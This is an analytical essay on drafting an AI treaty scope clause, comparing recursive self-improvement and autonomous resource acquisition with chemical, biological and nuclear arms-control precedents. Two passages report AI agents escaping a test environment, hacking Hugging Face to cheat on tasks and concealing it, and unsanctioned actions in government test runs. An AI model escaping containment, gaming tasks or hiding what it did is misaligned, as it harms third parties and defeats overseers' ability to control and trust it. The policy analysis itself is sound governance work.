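# Separating dangerous AI capabilities from beneficial uses in a treaty

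## What a treaty on AI would have to define

A treaty limiting advanced artificial intelligence would be an agreement between states on which AI systems, or which kinds of work on them, to ban and which to allow. No such treaty exists. One candidate for a ban is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI does the work that makes AI more capable, so that each generation speeds up the making of the next. Another is autonomous resource acquisition, in which an AI system obtains money, computing power, accounts or access without authorisation from a responsible person. Medical and scientific uses would presumably remain allowed, but they are hard to separate from banned work because the most capable systems are general-purpose models. A single model can write code, prove theorems and read medical scans, and the skills that make it useful to a chemist also make it useful to someone building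 the next AI model. Arms-control lawyers call such things dual use, meaning useful for both harmful and beneficial ends. Application-specific models, which do one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures, are much easier to write treaty rules for.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with hundreds of billions or more adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In the first large training run, developers train the network to predict trillions of fragments of text and code, one after another. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved them. Developers do not write the model's abilities in by hand. They discover them by testing after training, so a company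 cannot be sure before a run which capabilities the model will have.

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model, known as training compute. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A run of that size takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, which is hard to hide.

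In post-training, the next stage, developers show the model examples of good answers, then have it attempt a very large number of tasks and reinforce whatever led to success, such as a program that passes its tests or a reply that human raters preferred. Much of a model's skill as a programmer or research assistant comes from this stage, as does its tendency to refuse some requests. Inference means running the finished model to get outputs. The weights no longer change, but the same model usually solves harder problems when it has more computing time to reason, or when many copies work on a problem together. A treaty that counted only the first training run would therefore miss two later stages at which a system can become more capable.

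A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, with little human direction between steps. Most of the difference lies in the software around the model, and the model's weights can be identical in both cases. A chatbot's software passes the user's question to the model and displays the answer. An agent's software executes the model's output as a command, such as searching a site, running a program or sending a payment. It then feeds the result back to the model and repeats, perhaps thousands of times.

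AI agents can do harm before any customer uses them. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did it to cheat on their assigned tasks and then concealed it, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems and people in ten test runs.

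### What a scope clause does

A treaty's scope clause defines which things or activities the treaty covers. Inspections and penalties depend on this clause, as do exemptions, which allow named activities that the general ban would otherwise cover.

A vague scope clause can ban harmless work while allowing dangerous work. Suppose a draft treaty banned "AI that improves itself" without defining the phrase. A hospital that retrains its scan reader every month on cases its radiologists have corrected would, on a plain reading, be in breach. Meanwhile, an AI company might have its models write nearly all of its training code, choose the experiments and design the next model, while an engineer clicks to approve each step. The company could argue that its AI does not improve itself, because a person approves everything and the product is a different model. Stricter enforcement would not help, because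 inspectors would only close the hospital's programme sooner.

An unclear definition probably does more harm in a treaty than in a domestic statute. A national court can settle what a statute means, but each government first interprets a treaty for itself, and often no court can impose a common interpretation. Two rivals may therefore both believe they comply while each suspects the other of cheating.

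### Five things a rule can attach to

Drafters have five main options for pinning a rule down.

The first is an input, in practice computing power. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model on which others build) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The model in the worked example above would fall below that threshold, at about a fifth of it. Anyone with the records can count the operations, but the count is only a proxy for danger.

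A rule can also apply to a research activity, regardless of who does it or what it produces. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, called for such a rule in September 2026. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he urged every country to halt the development of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Enforcing that would mean monitoring researchers' daily work through their code and experiment logs.

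A capability rule covers what a system can do, regardless of whether anyone wants it to. For example, the Australian state of New South Wales includes limits on self-replication in its framework for assessing its agencies' AI. Evaluators can detect a capability before release if their tests elicit it.

Rules on use govern where and how people deploy a system. For example, the European Union's AI Act prohibits real-time remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, with certain exceptions, but this prohibition does not stop a researcher from studying the same software.

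Finally, purpose is what someone builds or holds a system for. The AI Act excludes systems marketed exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so the same software can fall inside or outside the law depending on its purpose. The Act uses purpose to exempt systems, but a treaty could equally use it to ban them.

The choice of what to define affects which ordinary activities a treaty would restrict. For example, a drug company might rent a frontier model, run it as an agent to look for antibiotics, and let the agent rewrite and retrain the search software. A rule on computing power would probably not cover the company, because it trains no large models. A rule against automated AI research might stop it. A capability rule would apply to the developer of the rented model and could take the model away from every customer. The company could continue if drug discovery were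 a permitted use. It could also continue under a purpose rule, but so could any firm that declared the same purpose and pursued a different one.

The options also differ in when a state can apply them. It can apply a rule on inputs or activities before a model exists, a rule on capabilities once there is something to test, and a rule on use generally only after deployment. A rule on use would have come too late for the Hugging Face hack, which happened during a test.

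### What twenty jurisdictions forbid now

The lines states draw domestically are a fair guide to what their negotiators would bring to a treaty. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty "AI middle powers", jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have influential markets or rules. They include the EU, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites. They accepted only primary texts, and when a completed search found no rule, they recorded its absence as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction. The researchers found 101 relevant instruments, including binding laws, strategies and unpassed bills.

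A prohibition can target a capability, a use, or an outcome, meaning a specified harmful result regardless of design or intent. Of 127 prohibitions sorted this way, 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the prohibitions on use are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capability. None defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect, and 56 percent do not specify who would notice a breach.

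The international debate on red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that AI systems must not show whatever the benefit, is largely about capabilities and about making developers demonstrate before release that a model lacks the dangerous ones. Researchers found almost no national practice on the gravest risks that a treaty could borrow. They found one prohibition on AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capability. They found slightly more on loss of control, but no two jurisdictions word their rules alike, and the rules share no threshold or trigger. Emirati ethics principles rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives humans. The New South Wales framework limits self-replication and requires a kill switch, Indian guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice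 obliges developers not to proceed in some circumstances.

Three quarters of the binding instruments impose duties without defining general-purpose AI or any equivalent, while nearly half of the non-binding ones define it. A treaty would need wording that is both precise and binding, and there are few national examples of that.

The lopsided count does not prove that governments reject capability bans. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are, and a state with no such developer can hardly inspect a training run. The study also excludes defence and national-security law, which may contain some of the missing bans. The study's explanation is that bans appear mostly where older law, such as criminal law or online-safety regulation, could be used to introduce them. That seems right, and it suggests that rules on capability will not develop from existing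 law without deliberate effort.

### Who is asking for limits

Scientists from China and the West drew up an early list of red lines in March 2024, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (IDAIS, 2024) says that no AI "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Copying here includes both making exact duplicates and creating new systems of similar or greater ability. On power seeking, the statement says that no AI system "should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".

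The words "able to" make the first of the two lines a rule on capability, though its proviso depends on what people approve. The second is a rule on conduct, and its scope depends on the word "unduly", which the scientists did not define. An agent that earns money for its owner by trading shares is increasing its resources in some sense, but presumably not unduly. IDAIS also proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, and that developers be required to show that their systems will not cross the lines.

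The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025, asked governments for an international political agreement on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, no such agreement exists. Schwab and colleagues report that the campaign's workshops converged on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities and lethal autonomous weapons. The campaign offered its red lines only as examples and left the list to governments. It did specify that the agreement should have a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent oversight body. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocked the campaign for leaving the hard part to others, which is a fair criticism as far as scope is concerned.

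In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed a narrower request. Pacing the Frontier (2026) asked Washington to back international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It focused on slowing automated AI research and did not call for a ban. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also called for a slowdown. Martin attributes the preference for pacing over pausing to a fatalistic belief in the industry that if the technology is possible, someone will eventually build it. Martin also describes a prisoner's dilemma in which no company will slow down without assurance that its rivals will not take advantage. A treaty could provide that assurance, but only if everyone can tell what counts as slowing down.

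On September 21, 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), initially signed by 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India had not signed, though the call remains open to other leaders. The signatories want mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". The call does not specify any thresholds or prohibit anything.

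### Where the diplomacy stands

One binding international treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It covers AI systems in general, and Schwab and colleagues found no provision in it on loss of control over AI or on AI help with weapons of mass destruction.

The leaders of nine states, including France, Japan and Britain, signed a declaration in Paris on November 9, 2026, together with nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States and China again did not sign. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That covers the stage when the summer's incidents occurred. But it is a declaration, with no prohibited category and no penalty. *AI firms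 sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks means of enforcement.

Washington and Beijing have their own channel for discussing AI risks, but neither has published a list of what the other may not build. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to it at the White House that month, but Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the UN that month, he also rejected any international scheme to govern AI. By November the plan had grown into a dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump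 administration's preferred word for AI generally, in which the two sides would also share testing methods, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen that month would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com.

Britain hopes to go further when it takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should be "built for science and medicine"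 and kept from bad actors. The last guardrail is an early form of a purpose rule. Burnham named RSI as the danger, but none of the guardrails forbids it. The government plans to seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The compact has no text yet, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says Britain needs the United States and China on board for it to succeed.

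## How existing treaties separate forbidden from permitted work

Treaties have dealt with dual use for half a century. They ban items according to purpose, list dangerous ones, offer access for peaceful uses in exchange for inspections, cap size, and exempt uses that society cannot yet do without. Most treaties combine several of these techniques. All of the techniques were designed for physical things such as germs, chemicals, uranium and refrigerants, so each would need adjusting to work for AI.

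### Banning by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Article I, as reprinted by National Academies Press, forbids states to make, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people, justifies both the type and the quantity. It does not list forbidden germs. A vaccine maker may therefore grow anthrax bacteria, but a state that grows the same strain to fill bombs breaches the treaty. A rule that forbids items based on why someone holds them, rather than what they are, is called a general purpose criterion.

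The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a more detailed version. Under Article II, which appears in NTI's *CWC Text Excerpts*, all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Their types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes. The convention leaves four groups of purposes free:

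- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not use toxicity as a method of warfare, such as fuelling rockets
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines permitted purposes but not chemical-weapons purposes, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements it, notes in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* The ban therefore covers any toxic chemical intended for a purpose that isn't permitted, even a chemical nobody has invented yet. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 was on none of the convention's lists at the time, but it was still a chemical weapon because they meant to poison someone with it.

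Inspectors cannot see intentions, so the wording on types and quantities matters. A few grams of ricin could be consistent with a research programme, but hundreds of kilograms could not. The OPCW calls this the principle of consistency.

A purpose rule is weak without inspectors, and the biological convention has none. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then ran a huge germ-weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Even honest governments can disagree about scope. Switzerland reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment the convention covers, arguing that hardly any equipment is useful only for biological warfare. The United States objected that no state should decide this unilaterally, and proposed judging items by their design and intended use. Few items would meet the American criteria, according to *The Biological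 Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross.

States can also stretch the purposes a treaty permits. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-like drugs into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than a hundred hostages died. Whether this counted as law enforcement, which the Chemical Weapons Convention permits, remained in dispute until 2021, when the convention's members voted that such use of aerosols did not.

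For AI, a purpose rule would need a short list of permitted purposes and some physical evidence of purpose to use in place of quantity. Such evidence is easy to imagine for an application-specific model. If a company says it is training a model to find antibiotics, inspectors could expect to see molecular data and a modest amount of computing. The test is much weaker for a general-purpose model, because the company can truthfully say that training on code and mathematics makes the model better at chemistry. The existing conventions would not fill this gap. *Bio Plus X* (Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin, 2019) found that biological arms control covers AI, robotics and 3D printing only in a limited and often indirect way. The biological convention covers a new pathogen however it was designed, but not the tool used to design it.

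### Grading chemicals by list and quantity

Alongside its purpose rule, the chemical convention has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that states must report and open to inspection. OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) stresses that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. States assign a chemical to a schedule by weighing how dangerous it is against how much legitimate industry uses it. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have "little or no use" for permitted purposes and that have served as weapons or closely resemble ones that have. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk but are not made in large commercial quantities, while industry may make Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk.

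The Chemical Weapons Convention's limits are in its Verification Annex. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes them in *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* and companion texts on Schedules 2 and 3. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the reporting thresholds for unlisted organic chemicals.

| Tier | Example | A site reports its activity above | Inspectors may visit above |
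|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 g a year for research or medicine | The same level |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the reporting level |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many solvents | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Only Schedule 1 chemicals have a limit on quantity. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Most production has to take place at one small facility approved by the state, with reaction vessels of at most 100 litres each. The rules still allow medical uses, and one of the nitrogen mustards on Schedule 1 is also a chemotherapy drug. States must normally give 30 days' notice before sending a Schedule 1 chemical abroad,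 but for up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison used in medical diagnosis, they need only give notice by the time of transfer.

Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of ballpoint-pen ink and a solvent for textile dyes, according to Haz-Map, a database of workplace hazards. It is also a precursor of sulfur mustard (mustard gas), and OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2018) uses the two chemicals to illustrate how the convention's schedules relate to each other.

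The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals according to their intended purpose and uses its schedules of listed chemicals to direct inspections. Suppose an ink factory uses 800 kilograms a year of thiodiglycol, which can also be used to make mustard gas. The factory reports nothing, because it is below the one-tonne threshold. At 5 tonnes, it must declare how much it used, how much it expects to use next year, and for what. At 50 tonnes, it is also open to inspections, which can come on as little as 48 hours' notice and last up to 96 hours. Inspectors check that the records match the declarations, that nobody has diverted the chemical, and that the site is not making anything on Schedule 1. At all these levels, the factory can make as much ink as it likes. But if its owner set aside 800 kilograms of thiodiglycol to make mustard gas, that stock would be a chemical weapon, even though it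 is too small to report.

Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, yet it is on Schedule 3, the Chemical Weapons Convention's least restrictive list, because industry depends on it. In 2021, about 82 percent of world demand was for making the ingredients of polyurethane, and another 13 percent was for polycarbonate plastic (Chemical Weekly, 2024). A limit like the one on sarin would have shut down much of the production of these plastics.

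This grading works because the most dangerous chemicals are mostly not the most useful ones. Hardly anyone needs sarin, and the chemicals that industry needs in bulk are usually poor weapons or several steps away from good ones. With frontier models, danger and usefulness rise together. The model best able to automate AI research is probably also the best at finding drugs, so it would belong on Schedule 1 for its danger and on Schedule 3 for its usefulness. Quantity limits would also be hard to apply to models, because anyone who holds a model's weights can easily copy them, which isn't possible with a chemical such as thiodiglycol. Such limits could apply to computing power, which can be counted.

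Many entries in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules define a whole family of molecules by a formula, so that a chemist cannot evade them by changing a side group, and then exempt harmless members by name, such as the pesticide fonofos. The OPCW's scientific advisers also warn against relying solely on registry numbers to identify a chemical, since variants of the same molecule can have different numbers. If an AI treaty listed models by product name, a developer could evade it in the same way, by slightly fine-tuning a listed model and releasing it under a new name, so the entry would have to cover derivatives too.

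### Peaceful access in exchange for inspection

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is a bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without. Those without promise never to make or acquire them. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as a state keeps its promise. It also commits members to sharing equipment and knowledge. Article III obliges the states without weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, mainly accounting and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Finke notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that this degree of control by an international body was unprecedented, and attributes it to governments' strong belief in the danger of nuclear war.

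Safeguards work because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and can be weighed. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors compare what enters a plant with what leaves it and investigate any shortfall. This accounting is less reliable at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its instruments are accurate to 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals.

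The right to peaceful use also lets a state legally come close to having a weapon. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to under 5 percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for bombs. When Iran's secret enrichment work came to light in 2002, Iran invoked Article IV, and years of argument failed to settle what it intended. The 2015 agreement instead capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and the stockpile at 300 kilograms, limits that inspectors could check without judging Iran's intentions. The United States left that agreement in 2018. A state can also leave the NPT itself on three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003, although Finke points out that the UN does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate.

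An AI version would guarantee access to medical and scientific systems in exchange for inspections. It would need an equivalent of plutonium, something that dangerous projects cannot do without and inspectors can count. Large clusters of AI chips are the obvious candidate, but they are far more common than plutonium, and permitted work uses them at the same scale as forbidden work. The 1 percent problem would also return, because a forbidden experiment at a company with hundreds of thousands of chips might use a share smaller than the inspectors' margin of error.

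### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Article V of the NPT covers peaceful nuclear explosions, a use that states have since abandoned. In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours and to release natural gas from rock. The United States carried out 27 such tests between 1961 and 1973 under its Plowshare programme, and the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred peaceful explosions, some to put out fires at gas wells. Article V provided for states without nuclear weapons to share in the benefits at low cost and under international observation.

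The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids non-nuclear states from acquiring nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", because its drafters knew that a nuclear explosive for digging a harbour could also be used as a bomb. Non-nuclear states could still buy the use of such explosives as a service, provided a nuclear power kept control of the device.

On May 18, 1974, India, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Nothing about the explosion itself could confirm or refute that description, but in 1997 Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the project, said that it had been a bomb. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. After the explosion, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation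 with India, and the main exporting countries set up what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their export controls.

The United States and the Soviet Union met the same difficulty two months later. In July 1974 they agreed to limit underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, but left peaceful explosions to a later agreement. Without a limit on those, either side could have tested a larger warhead and called it excavation. In the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976, they applied the same 150-kiloton limit to any single peaceful explosion instead of trying to tell the two purposes apart. A group of explosions could total as much as 1,500 kilotons, but only if the other side could measure each one separately, with observers on site. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has still not entered into force, bans every nuclear explosion, peaceful or not. In 2000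 the NPT's members agreed to interpret Article V in light of that ban.

Peaceful nuclear explosions are the closest precedent for recursive self-improvement (RSI). A laboratory might ask for permission to let AI redesign its own training methods, solely to produce a better model for cancer research. The resulting methods would work just as well for any other model, just as a nuclear explosive designed to dig a harbour also works as a bomb. A treaty should therefore probably treat such projects alike, whatever their declared purpose. But RSI would be harder to give up, because automated AI research is already valuable to the companies that do it. Peaceful explosions brought little benefit, and the gas they produced was radioactive and found no buyers.

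### Capping size

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped nuclear tests, whatever their purpose, at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side could monitor the other's tests from a distance with seismometers, so the cap looked easy to verify.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests proved hard to verify. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield *Y* from the magnitude *m* of the waves it produces, with a formula of the form *m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*. The constant *a* depends on the rock. Waves lose less strength under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, than under the American site in Nevada, so a formula that fitted Nevada exaggerated Soviet yields. With *b* at about 0.75, an error of 0.3 in *a* multiplies the estimate by 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, enough to make a legal test of 100 kilotons look like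 an illegal one of 250. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, and many seismologists attributed the accusations to this error. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on measurements at the test sites.

Because weapon designers could not predict yields exactly, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either government could ask for consultations. This provision is sensible to copy where AI developers cannot fully predict a system's capabilities.

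The cap did not stop American designers from developing warheads with yields above it. They tested these warheads at reduced yield, and the W88, which entered service at the end of the 1980s, has roughly three times the permitted test yield. A cap on training compute, the nearest AI equivalent, would have a similar weakness. Finke expects that such a cap would not pause AI development, even if set below the levels now in common use, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models. One advantage over the nuclear cap is that a developer can work out a run's size before starting it. But a compute cap would have to be lowered over time to stay as strict, because a training run of a given size yields a more capable model every year, whereas a 150-kiloton explosion is as destructive today as it was in 1974.

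### Exemptions that end

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing CFCs by 1996, except for essential uses. Under conditions the members set in 1992, a use was essential only if it was necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and if it had no technically and economically feasible alternative. A country could make new CFCs for an essential use only if it had taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions, and if existing or recycled stocks would not suffice.

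Asthma inhalers were the main exemption from the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFCs. Most inhalers used CFCs to push the drug into the lungs, and a sudden ban would have put patients at risk. Each year governments applied for a specific tonnage of CFCs, a panel of experts reviewed the requests, and the treaty's members voted on them. Meanwhile, manufacturers developed inhalers with other propellants, which took years because each new product needed clinical trials.

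The members then narrowed the exemption step by step. They required national transition plans and stopped treating new CFC inhalers as automatically essential after 2000. Later they made countries justify their requests drug by drug. American regulators ended the exemption for albuterol, the most common emergency inhaler, at the end of 2008, and the last exemptions anywhere expired in the mid-2010s. After the switch, many American patients paid more because patented inhalers replaced cheap generic ones, and the new propellants are potent greenhouse gases.

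A yearly exemption like the one for CFC inhalers is a better model for medical AI than a permanent exemption for "medicine". An applicant would have to name the system and the medical task, show that no safer system could do it, and apply again the next year. As application-specific models improved, fewer hospitals could claim they needed a restricted one. The weakness is that a hospital with the weights of a restricted model could use it for any other task, whereas a patient can do little with the CFCs in an inhaler except inhale them. The exemption would therefore have to cover supervised access to the model, not possession of it.

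### Danger without bad intent

A rule based on purpose suits chemical weapons because a nerve agent in a sealed drum harms no one until someone decides to use it. Such a rule offers less protection against accidents. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at Birmingham University's medical school, died of smallpox, almost certainly after catching it from a laboratory in the same building. The laboratory was doing legitimate research, so the Biological Weapons Convention did not prohibit its work.

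Much of the concern about advanced AI involves harm that no person intended. OpenAI was running a test when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a ban on building AI for criminal purposes would not have applied. A project to speed up AI research may likewise have an excellent purpose and still produce a system that nobody can control. An agent that acquires money or computers on its own is even less like the chemical case, because there may be no human purpose behind the act. A treaty's rules could depend on what the system was trying to do, but researchers cannot yet establish that reliably enough for one government to accuse another on that basis.

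Defenders of the arms-control analogy can reply that purpose is only one of the techniques above, and that other restrictions apply regardless of intent. The one-tonne ceiling on Schedule 1 chemicals binds hospitals as well as armies, and the 150-kiloton limit applied even to nuclear explosions meant for digging canals. After Parker's death, the world's laboratories destroyed their smallpox stocks or gave them up, until only two, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, officially held any. The World Health Organization now reviews proposed research on the virus.

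I think this reply is right, but it moves the difficulty.

A list or a cap needs something measurable that tracks the danger, and someone has to keep it current. The chemical schedules went unchanged from 1997 until states first amended them in 2019, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). The new entries, which included Novichok agents, took effect in June 2020, 27 months after one was used in the Salisbury attack. Until then the purpose rule covered the unlisted agents, but such a rule could not fill the same gap for an AI system that is dangerous whatever its makers intend.

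The Montreal Protocol has a quicker procedure. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of developed members and a majority of developing members can tighten the limits on chemicals already controlled, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratification. An AI treaty would need to be updated at least that quickly, and its members would have to accept in advance that others could outvote them on what their companies may build.

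## What counts as recursive self-improvement

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument behind today's concern about recursive self-improvement (RSI). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the passage and asks what the "self" in RSI is. The question is fair because an AI model rarely changes itself and usually helps to build a different model, which then replaces it.

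Good's conclusion does not follow from his premises alone. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and that progress may be limited by something other than intelligence, such as computing power. Good also began with a machine that outdoes people at everything, but AI began to speed up AI research while it was still worse than a good researcher at much of the job. A treaty would have to deal with this intermediate stage, which his argument omits.

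### How the definitions differ

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes recursive self-improvement as "an AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The word "fully" excludes an AI that writes all the code and runs all the experiments but needs a person to decide what to try next. A system would count once it could build its successor, even if nobody had let it, because the definition only requires it to be "capable of" doing so.

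The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, defines RSI more loosely in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. An AI system becomes able to improve "its own architecture, training process, or underlying code" enough to be "meaningfully more capable", and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. The definition allows human help but requires this second round of improvement. The hospital scan reader in the earlier example does not qualify, even though it is retrained every month, because a better scan reader is no better at building scan readers. The institute expects RSI to arrive gradually and says there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, who directs the institute's AI security research, discusses how to distinguish RSI from routine AI development.

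Whether a case counts as RSI can depend on the definition. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses Gemini models to write and test algorithms. Engineers gave it a piece of code used to train Gemini, and it made that code 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1 percent. This was not RSI by Anthropic's definition, because people chose the task and designed the next model, but it arguably was by the institute's, if 1 percent is "meaningful" and AlphaEvolve then used the next Gemini.

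The same ambiguity makes companies' announcements hard to compare. OpenAI has written that it sees "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in today's systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, while Anthropic writes that "we are not there yet". The two companies may be describing much the same situation.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) because people use it inconsistently. If RSI means only that a technology contributes to its own improvement, they note, it could apply to almost any technology in history. They ask instead whether AI progress has reached "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems can keep progress speeding up without any growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power. This definition avoids arguments about autonomy and comes closest to what people fear. Its drawback for a treaty is that inspectors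 would need several quarters of data to infer the acceleration, and by then it would be well under way.

### The thresholds companies set themselves

Developers' safety frameworks contain the most specific wording so far. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches the "Critical" level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

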